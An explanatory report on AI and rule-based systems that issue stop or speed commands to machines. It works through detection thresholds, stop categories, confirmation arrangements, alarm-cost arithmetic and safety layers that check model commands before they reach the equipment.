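# AI systems that stop machines or change their speed: safeguards and human confirmation

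## How a model's output becomes a command to a machine

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems control machines directly. A program reads a camera or a set of gauges, and its output stops an engine, brakes a lorry or changes the speed of a motor. The output is either a stop command, which brings a machine to rest or shuts it down, or a speed command, which raises, lowers or limits the machine's speed. Factories, mines, ships and road vehicles all use such automatic commands, but many of the programs that issue them contain no AI, only a rule such as "shut the engine down if the oil pressure falls below this value".

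A wrong stop command halts a production line or leaves a car standing in fast traffic, while a wrong warning wastes someone's attention. Engineers can require a person to approve each command before it reaches the machine, but the harm may occur before that person answers. How much to leave to the program depends on how often it errs and how badly the machine could hurt people during the wait for approval.

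### From the camera to the motor

Suppose an industrial mixer has a steel tub, an electric motor that turns heavy blades, and a hatch through which workers add material. A camera watches the hatch and the floor around it. When a worker walks up and leans in, several steps must happen before the blades slow or stop, and most of those steps involve a number that somebody had to choose.

Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025), in *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, published one such chain in enough detail to follow, though their machine was a robot arm. Their program resizes each camera frame to 640 by 640 pixels and passes it to YOLOv8n, a small neural network that finds objects in pictures. The network returns 8,400 candidate boxes per frame. Each box comes with four numbers for its position and size and 80 raw scores, one for each kind of object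 that the network can label. The program converts every raw score *l* into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.62, and a raw score of 1 becomes 0.73. The program accepts a box as a person if "person" has the highest of the 80 values and that value exceeds 0.65. If a worker's box scores 0.62, the program therefore rejects it, and the later steps in the chain do not register the worker. Although the value resembles a probability, the formula does not ensure that 65 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.65 contain a person.

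The program then chooses "stop" if the person is in the middle half of the picture and "slow" if the person is in the left or right quarter. If it has detected nobody for three seconds, it returns to "normal". Position in the picture is a crude measure of distance, since someone far behind the robot could also appear in the middle. It works in this laboratory because a wall closes off the area behind the robot.

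The "slow" command does not take full effect at once. The arm normally takes 5 seconds for a movement and should take 10 when somebody is near. To avoid a jerk, the program chooses the duration *d* that minimises

J(d) = α(d − d_desired)² + β(d − d_prev)²

where d_prev is the previous duration, α is 1 and β is 0.85, and *d* must stay between 4 and 11 seconds. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = (αd_desired + βd_prev) / (α + β). Going from 5 towards 10, the first pass yields about 7.7 seconds and the next about 8.9. A stop skips this smoothing.

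Pippera Badguna and colleagues sent their commands straight to the robot. On a mixer, the command would more often go to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that many times a second reads its inputs, runs a short program and sets its outputs. The PLC passes the command to the drive, the electronics that power the motor and set its speed. The drive changes the current, and the blades change speed as fast as their momentum allows.

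Intenseye's *Hard Stop*, a product page from a company that sells camera-based safety monitoring, lists mixers among the uses of such a chain. A camera detects a hand crossing an invisible plane in front of the blades, a computer on the site scores the severity, and a relay signals the PLC to stop the machine. The company claims that the machine stops about 0.8 seconds after detection, but no single figure can hold for every machine, because a loaded mixer takes longer to stop than a light conveyor. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a person closer than that could reach the machine before it stops. Intenseye presents the product as an addition to the physical guards that a machine must have, not a replacement for them.

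The PLC can also hold back a doubtful command. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes earlier work by Maślanka and colleagues, who connected a smart camera to a PLC and had the PLC check three consecutive outputs before acting. False positives fell by 28% compared with the camera alone. Their camera inspected products, so the figure doesn't directly apply to the safety of people. If a camera wrongly raised an alarm in 5% of frames and the mistakes were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 tries, and nearly all the false positives would vanish. A fall of only 28% suggests that the mistakes came in runs, as they would if the same glare or odd shape caused an error in frame after frame. The check also delays the response. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames adds a fifth of a second before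 the blades begin to slow.

### Learned models and fixed rules

YOLOv8n is a learned model: a training program adjusted the network's internal numbers until its answers matched the labels on a large set of pictures, without anyone writing down what a person looks like. With a fixed threshold rule, by contrast, an engineer picks a quantity and a limit, and the controller compares the measured value with the limit. Many diesel engines have such rules for coolant temperature and oil pressure, with responses that go from a warning to reduced power to shutdown.

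Fixed rules and learned models fail in different ways. An engineer can test a fixed rule on either side of its limit and know what it will do everywhere else, so failures usually come from a bad sensor or a limit that does not suit the situation. No such test exists for a learned model. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a model's outputs are statistical estimates that cannot be trusted on inputs unlike the training data, and that the model has difficulty recognising such inputs. The report compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on a well-known image-labelling test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts pictures while the other normally counts hours of operation, and labelling photographs is a different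 task from spotting a worker at a hatch. But the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of unit, and the National Academies judge it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

Most systems in use combine the two, with a learned model to interpret the scene and fixed rules to turn its output into a command. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran such a system on a working production line for electric motors in Pohang, South Korea. Two robot arms soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence. A laser scanner measured the space in three dimensions, and a program divided it into cubes 5 centimetres wide. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated the probability that a foreign object filled each cube, and the program counted every cube above 0.5 as occupied. If more than 0.1%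 of the inner zone was occupied, the robots stopped. If only the outer zone, which reached 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, exceeded 0.1%, they slowed to 70% of normal speed.

A fixed rule turns the network's estimate into a command, and that rule's limits matter as much as the network does. In a zone of one cubic metre, a limit of 0.1% is one litre, about the volume of a forearm. In a larger zone, a larger intrusion would stay below the limit. Kim and colleagues call their monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and they kept the robot's built-in collision stop as a backup.

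Cases without a learned model belong in a study of AI and machine control because a stop command has the same effect on a machine, such as a mixer, whether a neural network or a pressure switch triggered it. Fixed rules have also been stopping engines for far longer than neural networks have, and accidents involving them show how a badly timed stop affects a ship or its crew. However, these accidents can't be used to estimate how often a learned model will make errors such as mistaking a shadow for a worker.

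### Kinds of command and the three stop categories

The mildest command is a speed limit, which keeps the mixer from turning faster than a set rate while someone stands nearby. A slow-down reduces the mixer's current speed. A controlled stop uses the motor to brake the blades to rest, and the most drastic command cuts the motor's power immediately.

Engineers classify stops using the categories of IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. According to the standard's wording, as reproduced by the motor maker JVL, a category 0 stop is uncontrolled and removes power immediately. A category 1 stop is controlled, and power stays on until the machine is at rest and then goes off. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes category 2 as a controlled stop after which the drives stay powered.

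A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, but the machine may keep moving. Without a brake, the mixer's blades coast, and a heavy load can keep them turning for some time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has stopped moving. If the drive can brake, a category 1 stop may well stop the blades sooner than a category 0 stop. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a robot controller manual, describes a stop in which the motors brake the arm for about a second before the power goes off. Robots usually have brakes for category 0 as well, but according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint then brakes as hard as it can and the arm may leave its planned path.

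Category 2 suits a short pause because the machine can resume at once, but a single faulty speed command could also start a stopped mixer turning. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* says that category 2 may be used only to change the operating mode, not to shut a machine down in the event of danger. The mixer needs a category 0 or 1 stop when a worker reaches into the tub.

### Four arrangements between program and person

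The same camera and the same mixer allow four divisions of labour.

In recommendation-only mode, the system proposes an action and a person carries it out. For example, a screen shows the operator that someone is at the hatch, and the operator presses the ordinary stop button. The program has no connection to the PLC.

With confirmation before action, the system prepares the stop command but sends it only after the operator approves. Unlike a system that only advises the operator, this one is connected to the PLC, so a software fault could send a command that nobody approved.

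Action with veto requires the operator to act to block a command, rather than to approve it. For example, the system announces that the mixer will stop in three seconds and sends the command unless the operator objects in time.

When the system acts without asking, it sends the command at once. The operator learns of this when the blades slow, and may be able to restart the mixer afterwards.

The four arrangements differ most clearly when the operator has stepped away and nobody answers. The mixer keeps turning in recommendation-only mode and under confirmation before action, but stops under the other two.

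These arrangements condense the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about operating underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or suggests one, which corresponds to recommendation-only mode. Level 5 is confirmation before action, and level 6 is action with veto. From level 7 to level 10 the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

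A single level rarely describes a whole machine, because stopping and restarting carry different risks. The robots of Kim and colleagues restarted automatically once workers had moved away. This would be reckless for the mixer, because the camera can't see a worker who has climbed into the tub to clean it, and a program that detects nobody would start the blades. A sensible design stops the mixer automatically but restarts it only after a person has looked inside and confirmed.

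### False stops, missed stops and the devices that limit them

A false stop is an automatic stop or slowing when there was no hazard, which drivers call phantom braking. A missed stop is a failure to stop or slow when there was one. Changing a threshold makes one of these errors less common and the other more common. If the engineers raise the minimum score for "person" from 0.65 to 0.8, the mixer will stop for fewer sacks and shadows, but it will also fail to stop for more half-hidden workers.

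Training also affects the balance between false stops and missed stops. When Kim and colleagues trained their network on simulated scenes alone, it tended to report obstacles in empty space, which would have caused false stops on the line. They corrected this by adding less than eight minutes of recordings from the real workstation with nobody present, all labelled as empty. Such recordings can teach a network when not to react, but they provide no evidence about missed stops. The simulated half of the training used moving boxes in place of workers.

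False stops can also lead to missed ones. Intenseye says that light curtains, rows of beams that stop a machine when anything breaks them, cause so many needless stops that workers bypass them. The company sells a rival product and so has an interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is plausible, since a bypassed guard can't stop the machine when someone is in danger.

Safeguards outside the program limit both errors. An override is a control that lets a person cancel or replace an automatic command. For instance, a key switch can let the operator run the mixer when glare on the camera keeps triggering stops, but it can cancel correct stops just as easily. An interlock is a fixed rule, in hardware or software, that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. On the mixer, a switch on the hatch cuts power to the motor while the hatch is open, whatever the camera reports. Interlocks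 depend on the machine state, which is the equipment's current condition, such as its speed or whether a guard is closed.

A safety layer is a program separate from the AI model that checks each command and refuses any outside set limits, such as an order to run the mixer above its rated speed. A separate controller can also compare sensors with one another. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes such a controller for orchard machines, which would trigger a stop if one sensor detects a person within 4 metres and the camera finds no high-visibility vest.

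### When standing still is not safe

All these devices need a safe state to fall back on when something goes wrong, which is the condition in which the machine does least harm. For the mixer, this is nearly always standing still, so its designers can make the blades stop if a cable breaks or a camera fails. Intenseye uses "fail-safe" in this sense, for a device engineered to stop the machine. Stopping can still cause harm in some cases, because some chemical mixtures overheat unless they are stirred continuously, and blades that stop on a trapped arm may hold it there.

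A ship in a storm needs its engines to keep its bow to the waves and stay off the shore, so an automatic shutdown that protects an engine from damage can endanger everyone aboard. This happened in 2019, when the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power off Norway. Its shutdowns followed fixed protective rules and involved no learned model. If a system needs the crew's confirmation before a shutdown and they don't answer, the engines keep running, which may be the better outcome. If nobody answers a request to stop the mixer, it also keeps running, and a worker could lose an arm.

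A car on a motorway falls between the two. Braking to a halt is right if a lorry has overturned ahead, but dangerous if the road is clear and traffic is closing from behind. When the car's own equipment fails, the safe state is usually a standstill off the carriageway. Cutting the power cannot get the car there, because the sensors, brakes and steering have to keep working until it has left the traffic.

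## When waiting for a person helps: time, error rates and costs

### Time converted into distance

A worker who walks towards a machine keeps walking while someone else decides whether to stop it, so engineers can express a delay for confirmation in metres. ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards, provides the formula. In its older form, which Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* reproduces, the distance between the safeguard and the danger point must be at least

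S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching arm. T is the total response time, from the moment someone enters the detection zone until the machine has stopped. C is an allowance for how far a person can get before the safeguard reacts. *Effectiveness of safeguards using safety distances*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the example of a hand reaching between two beams of a light curtain.

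Suppose the mixer stops within the 0.8 seconds that the vendor Intenseye claims. That time is counted from detection, so it excludes any time the camera needs to recognise a person. In 0.8 seconds a walking person covers 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 metres. If an operator needs another 3 seconds to look at a screen and approve the stop, T rises to 3.8 seconds and the distance to 6.08 metres. Keyence gives C as 0.85 metres, about the length of an arm, for a light curtain that detects bodies but not hands. Adding this makes the distances 2.13 metres without confirmation and 6.93 metres with it.

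The formula also gives how long the system can wait for an answer. If the camera detects someone 3 metres from the blades, that time is (3 − 0.85) / 1.6 − 0.8, or about half a second. Nobody can reliably judge a picture that quickly.

T must also be a worst case. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, engineers who measure T must use the highest of ten readings. Ten readings may be enough for a motor and its brake, but an operator's response time has no highest value to put into the formula. An operator who usually answers in 3 seconds may be on the telephone, and one who has left the room won't answer at all. The formula also assumes that people walk, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) does not cover people who run, jump or fall.

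The 2024 edition of the standard keeps K × T but replaces C with separate allowances, one for reach and one for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. It also adds a term for a hazard that moves. A driverless truck approaching at 2 metres a second covers 6 metres during the 3-second wait, and the person covers 4.8, so the wait adds 10.8 metres to the required separation.

Engineers could try to gain the time by detecting people earlier, but the system would then have to cover a larger area. On an open floor, a circle with a radius of 6.93 metres has more than ten times the area of one with a radius of 2.13 metres, and many of the people in the outer part are only passing. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same trade-off in collision warnings for drivers. Earlier alerts leave more time to respond, but more of them are unnecessary.

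Other hazards develop slowly. If a bearing takes an hour to heat up to the point of damage, waiting three minutes for a person uses only a twentieth of that time. Whether the system should ask a person then depends on how often the alarm and the person are wrong, and on the consequences of their mistakes.

### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Suppose a camera system detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.01% of checks where there is no hazard. If one check in 100,000 involves a hazard, ten million checks include 100 hazards, and the system detects 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 checks produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of all alarms (99 of about 1,099) are real.

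Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *p* is the share of checks with a hazard (the base rate), *h* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

P = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

If the system caught every hazard, P would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise P to about 50%.

The figures for the mixer are invented, but the argument is established. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied it to devices that warn drivers of an imminent crash in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They argued that even if a device is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false because crashes are so rare. The arithmetic is the same if the device applies the brakes instead of sounding a buzzer.

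Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call P the positive predictive value. They suggest that operators get a sense of it from experience, but not of the detection rate. The mixer's operator would see ten false alarms for every real one and could easily conclude that the system is poor, although it misses only one hazard in a hundred. When there is no alarm, the probability of a hazard is about one in ten million.

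The calculation counts every check separately, but camera errors tend to come in runs, and a hundred false frames in a row would cause only one false stop. To predict how often a machine will stop, engineers should therefore count each run as one episode.

### The probability at which stopping pays

An alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven can still justify a stop. Let C_false be the cost of a false stop, such as lost production and a spoiled batch, and C_miss the cost of a missed one, such as a crushed hand. If the probability of a hazard is P, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false, because the stop is wasted when there is no hazard. Carrying on has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when P × C_miss exceeds (1 − P) × C_false, which rearranges to

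P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If the two cost the same, it is 50%. At the mixer's 9%, stopping is better if a miss costs more than about ten times as much as a false stop.

The calculation has to include a cost for false stops, because a system that kept a mixer stopped all day would never miss a necessary stop. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes the same problem in a model of people and programs that check for errors, where a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything if false alarms had no limit or cost.

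A milder command has a lower threshold. If slowing the blades costs a tenth as much as a false stop and prevents the injury equally well, the threshold falls from about 1% to 0.1%. Equal prevention is a hard condition to meet because slow blades can still injure, but slowing them may shorten a later stop and leave more time to ask a person.

### Acting at once compared with asking

Asking for confirmation can go wrong in three ways. The answer may come too late, the person may reject a true alarm, or the person may approve a false one. The first two leave a real hazard without a stop in time, so call their combined share of true hazards *q*. Call the share of false alarms that the person approves *w*. The expected costs per alarm are

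acting at once: (1 − P) × C_false

asking: P × q × C_miss + (1 − P) × w × C_false

Asking is cheaper when

q < (1 − P)(1 − w) × C_false / (P × C_miss)

If the hazard probability is 9%, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false stop, and the operator wrongly approves 20% of false alarms, asking is better only when late or wrong answers occur in fewer than about 8% of true hazards (0.91 × 0.8 / (0.09 × 100)). If 5% of answers come too late and the operator rejects 3% of the remaining true alarms, *q* is just under 8% and asking is slightly better. If the operator rejects 4% instead, asking is worse.

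This result assumes that a late answer is as bad as no answer, that an approval in time prevents all the harm, and that a false stop costs the same whoever orders it. It also leaves out the cost of the operator's attention. If each question costs a twentieth of a false stop, the limit drops to about 7.5%. The limit depends far more on how the cost of a miss compares with that of a false stop. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, asking is better only when *q* is below 0.8%, and if it costs ten times as much, the limit is about 80%. Better alarms also make asking harder to justify, because fewer false stops remain for the operator to prevent. If half the alarms were real and a miss cost 100 times as much as a false stop, the limit would also be 0.8%.

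A third choice is to do nothing. With *q* at 5%, *w* at 20% and the same 100-to-1 ratio, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when the hazard probability is below about 0.2%, asking has the lowest from there to about 14%, and acting at once has the lowest above that. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz considered how to combine automatic help with user control in office software, using a scheduling program called LookOut as his example. In that setting, a needless question briefly irritates the user, and a late answer rarely injures anyone.

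*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a person who uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of a hazard after the automatic result, then sets the best response threshold for that probability. With the mixer's figures, the operator should approve the stop unless what they see is about ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real hazard. A blurred or half-blocked picture is therefore a reason to approve, because an operator who waits to be sure will reject too many true alarms.

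The same model limits what the pair can achieve together. It uses d′, the distance in standard deviations between the evidence with a hazard and the evidence without one, and the combined value cannot exceed

d′_max = √(d′_human² + d′_automation²)

A camera system with 99% detection and 0.01% false alarms has a d′ of about 6.0. An operator who rejects 5% of true alarms and approves 20% of false ones has a d′ of about 2.5. Together they can reach at most 6.5, and only if the operator's evidence is independent of the camera's, for example because the operator can see the machine through a window. An operator who sees only the camera picture will tend to be fooled by the same shadows as the system.

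*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models a person and an automatic monitor whose evidence partly overlaps. Designers usually set the monitor's alarm threshold to get the best balance of detections and false alarms from the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best results once a person checks the alarms. A company that adds a confirmation step to an automatic stop should therefore choose the threshold again.

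### Human or automation, and how much time is left

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, asked which of the two should have the job of detecting a failure in the first place. Their expected-value analysis requires the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for the human and for the automation, the costs and benefits of wrong and correct decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If correct decisions count as zero, the expected cost per check for either candidate is

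p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

where *m* is that candidate's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The candidate with the lower cost gets the job.

Suppose a human observer misses 20% of hazards but raises only a tenth as many false alarms as the camera system. Over 10 million checks, the camera misses one hazard and causes 1,000 false stops, while the human misses 20 and causes 100. If a miss is as bad as 100 false stops, the camera's errors are equivalent to 1,100 false stops and the human's to 2,100, so the camera should decide when to stop the machine. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false stops, the totals are 1,010 and 300, so the human should decide. The totals are equal when a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false stop. People who agree on every error rate can therefore still disagree about who should decide, if they weigh misses differently.

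These inputs don't include time, but a model that Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation* does. It covers an engine failure during an aircraft's take-off run. The pilot should brake if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to brake. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong and late decisions both have costs.

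Inagaki used the expected loss after an alert to prove that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the situation. The proof depends on the model's assumptions and involves no learned model, but it shows why a fixed rule such as "a person always confirms" can be right at one moment and wrong a few seconds later.

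Inagaki also criticized the wording of the alert. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out what to do under extreme time pressure. He proposed also displaying "Go" or "Abort". A request for confirmation on a factory screen can have the same problem if it reports "object in zone 3" and leaves the operator to work out which button to press.

Action with veto is worth considering when the hazard leaves some time. Suppose that a ten-second wait does no harm, that the operator is absent for 10% of alarms, and that an operator who is present wrongly refuses 3% of true stops and allows 20% of false ones. Suppose also that 9% of alarms are real and that a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false stop. The average loss per alarm, measured in false stops, is then 1.3 for confirmation before action, 0.9 for acting at once and 0.5 for action with veto.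 Confirmation does badly because every absence during a real hazard becomes a missed stop. With a veto, an absence causes an error only during a false alarm, and that error is a false stop, which is much less serious. If the hazard can strike within the ten seconds, this advantage shrinks or disappears.

In a simulation that Inagaki summarises, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) compared the same three arrangements in a nuclear power plant where a steam generator tube had burst. The emergency procedure included shutting off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. They varied the reliability of the simulated operators and automation. Action with veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, while action without asking placed the least mental load on the operator.

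### Confirming a stop and confirming a restart

While a request to stop the mixer goes unanswered, the blades keep turning and someone could lose an arm. A late answer to a restart request loses only some production, because the mixer stays still until the answer comes. The walking distance in the separation formula matters for a stop because someone may be approaching moving blades. Before a restart the blades are at rest, so the person checking the tub can take several minutes.

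The errors also combine differently for stops and restarts. Suppose the camera misses 1% of people, the operator makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and the two failures are independent. When the operator must confirm a stop, either failure is enough to leave a person in danger, so the chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. That is about six times the rate for the camera alone. When the operator must confirm a restart, a person in the tub is in danger only if the camera misses them and the operator wrongly approves. The chance of both is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is a twentieth of the rate for the camera alone.

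The second figure depends on the operator actually inspecting the machine. An operator who approves the restart by looking only at the camera picture that the program has just misread adds very little. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) also includes requirements on where to put manual safety controls in relation to people inside the guarded space. Someone in that space who can reach the restart button could start the machine and injure themselves or a colleague hidden behind it.

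The same reasoning applies to any approval to proceed, such as permission to raise a motor's speed or let a driverless truck leave a junction, if waiting is safe. When stopping is dangerous, as for an aircraft beyond V1 or a ship in a storm, an automatic restart may be safer than one that waits for a person.

### What the calculations omit

The formulas need probabilities that may be unknown. If the true base rate were one hazard in a million checks instead of one in 100,000, the share of real alarms would fall from 9% to just under 1%. At a 100-to-1 cost ratio, this would turn a clear case for stopping into a near tie. Engineers can measure the share of real alarms once a system is running. *From Alarms to Probabilities* did this for vibration alarms on industrial machines by having people review samples from each alarm level and correcting the results for the reviewers' measured errors.

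Missed hazards are harder to count. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of them, testers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the system checks once a second and one check in 100,000 involves a hazard, 300 hazards would take nearly a year to occur. Staged trials are quicker, but a volunteer who walks up to a machine on cue may be easier to detect than a tired worker who stumbles.

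The formulas also assume that each false stop costs the same, however many came before it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* gives a reason to doubt this. Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses, so most alarms are false, and operators who lose trust in them respond more slowly or not at all. In laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most participants ignored many alarms when half or fewer were real, though this was far less common when they could check an alarm against other data. If an operator approved the mixer's stops at random, at a rate matching the 9% of its alarms that are real, they would reject 91% of the real hazards.

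Unwanted stops differ in how they affect trust. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, distinguish false alarms, which occur at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, whose trigger the driver can see but does not consider dangerous. A single value for C_false does not capture this difference. A worker who understands why the mixer stopped may be annoyed but still believe the next alarm, whereas unexplained stops give the worker a reason to switch the system off.

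Finally, a wrong decision may harm people who have no say in it. A false stop of the mixer mainly costs its owner money. When a car brakes for no reason on a motorway, the driver behind may be hurt, so C_false can approach C_miss and the threshold for braking can rise from 1% towards 50%. A manufacturer that counts only the harm to its own customers would set the threshold too low. Asking the driver for confirmation doesn't solve this, because the people in the car behind cannot answer and may have less than a second to react to the driver's decision.

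## How safeguards around the model work

A program can check a command much faster than a person can. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that decides whether a mobile robot's main controller may stay in charge. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. Such a check fits easily into the half second that may remain before a worker reaches the blades. However, a fixed check blocks only what an engineer has foreseen, and it needs correct information about the machine.

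### One speed command through six checks

Suppose the mixer's blades are turning at 200 revolutions per minute (rpm). An operator types a request into a chat window, and a language model, a program trained to predict text, turns it into a command to run the mixer at 350 rpm. A safety layer with six checks sits between the model and the drive.

The layer compares the name of the variable with a list of those the model may change. The list includes mixer speed but not the setting that disables the hatch switch, so the layer would refuse a command to change that setting. In *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, an email exchange among particle accelerator engineers, Henderson (2023) recommends giving a model access only to the controls its task requires. In the same exchange, Joshua Einstein-Curtis objects to relying mainly on access permissions because they lie outside the controller.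 He would rather build a controller that cannot output anything damaging. The list of variables doesn't prevent damaging commands, since it would accept a mixer speed of 3,500 rpm.

If the permitted range is 0 to 400 rpm, a range check would refuse a command for 3,500 rpm, which could result from one extra zero in 350. Dale Peterson's *its out top 20 secure plc coding practices* (2021), a commentary on a list of programming practices for PLCs, claims that such a check would certainly have stopped the command in the reported attack on the water plant at Oldsmar, Florida. Wypior's *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 9* recommends repeating the operator screen's limits inside the PLC, so that they also apply to commands that don't go through the screen. However, a range check would accept 350 rpm whether the tub is full or empty, even if that speed is safe in only one of those states.

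The rate-of-change check compares the new speed with the old one. If the limit is 50 rpm per step, the layer refuses a jump from 200 to 350 rpm or spreads it over three steps. A step limit alone is weak because a model could still take the mixer from 200 to 400 rpm in four seconds by adding 50 rpm every second. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a safety layer, tested on a Korean plant, that also limits the cumulative change and enforces a waiting time. On the mixer, these limits should apply only to speed increases, because slowing down gradually could cause an injury that slowing down quickly would have prevented.

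Interlocks depend on the machine state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, use this same command as an example. Their rules for a mixing tank allow 350 rpm when the tank is 50% full and forbid it at 5%. A checker that reads only the text of the command receives identical input in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it is right once and wrong once. If it allows the command at random with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* at 50% and 1 − *q* at 5%, so the expected number of right answers is

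q + (1 − q) = 1

A more capable model cannot improve on this without information about the tank. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the tank's rules themselves and sent no commands to equipment, but their argument applies to any machine on which the same command is safe in one state and dangerous in another. An interlock can get the necessary information only from a sensor. The switch on the mixer's hatch can show that the hatch is closed, but not that the tub is empty.

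The sensor reading must also be recent. Suppose the interlock requires the tank to be at least 10% full, and the tank is draining by 2 percentage points a second. If the last reading was 25% and is ten seconds old, the true level is 5%, but the interlock still allows the command. Rejecting readings more than half a second old would keep the error to one percentage point. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of language models that respond to faults in process plants, warns that a plausible action can be unsafe if it comes late. Since a language model may take several seconds to answer, the interlock should use a reading taken just before the command goes out, not the one that the model received.

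A freshness check won't detect a level sensor that is stuck at 50% and keeps sending that value with new time stamps. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), the list that Peterson discusses, recommends cross-checking different measurements. For example, if the outlet valve is open and the level reading stays at 50%, something is wrong with the valve or the sensor.

After sending the command, the layer reads the value back. This reveals a lost message, a command sent to the wrong address, or a unit error that turned 350 into 35. Reading back the set speed confirms only that the drive received the number, so a separate speed sensor is needed to confirm that the blades are turning at that speed. The read-back also comes too late to prevent a bad command.

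Engineers should put the checks in ordinary program code, because a model may not follow written instructions. *APEXA* (2026) describes control software for a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. The server that drives the motors runs five fixed checks before every motor command, covering limit switches, software limits, movements of more than half the range, speed, and how long a motor may jog. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine on which the same interlocks apply to the operator's panels and to the language model. Nobody had tested that machine's safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. The study also notes that a recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror.

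All six checks apply only to commands the model sends. If the camera fails to detect a worker at the hatch, the model sends no stop command, so the layer has nothing to check and the blades keep turning.

### Why the protective system is separate

To catch that kind of failure, engineers need a device that monitors the machine itself. Large engines have safety systems that do this with fixed shutdown rules and no learned model. MAN Diesel & Turbo's *System description* (2010) describes one for an engine that drives a generator. It monitors the engine's operating data and shuts the engine down when a value passes its limit. The triggers include overspeed, low oil pressure and overheated cooling water. The system acts directly on the emergency shutdown device and on the stop function of the governor, which regulates the engine's speed. It also sends a signal that opens the generator switch.

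Because of this direct connection, the engine can stop even if the program that normally sets its speed has crashed or is sending bad commands. But the safety system and this program are not necessarily physically separate. MAN's safety system is part of the engine's display module, so a fault in the module could affect both.

Wärtsilä's product guide for its 31 engine (2016) describes a comparable safety module. The module has redundant power supplies, speed inputs and control of the stop solenoid, the electromagnetic device that stops the engine. It also checks its sensors, solenoids and wires for faults. A warning comes before a shutdown and may give the crew time to reduce the load or start another engine. The warning helps only with faults that develop slowly, because an engine that suddenly loses its load can overspeed before anyone reacts.

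The shutdown also latches, meaning the engine stays off until someone resets it. The reset is a form of confirmation before a restart. Without a latch, an engine that stopped for overspeed could start again with the same fault, because its speed would fall below the limit and the fault would seem to have cleared.

Wärtsilä's module also offers a shutdown override, depending on the application. The same engine can need different override rules in different places, because a ship in a storm may need the override but a factory generator seldom does.

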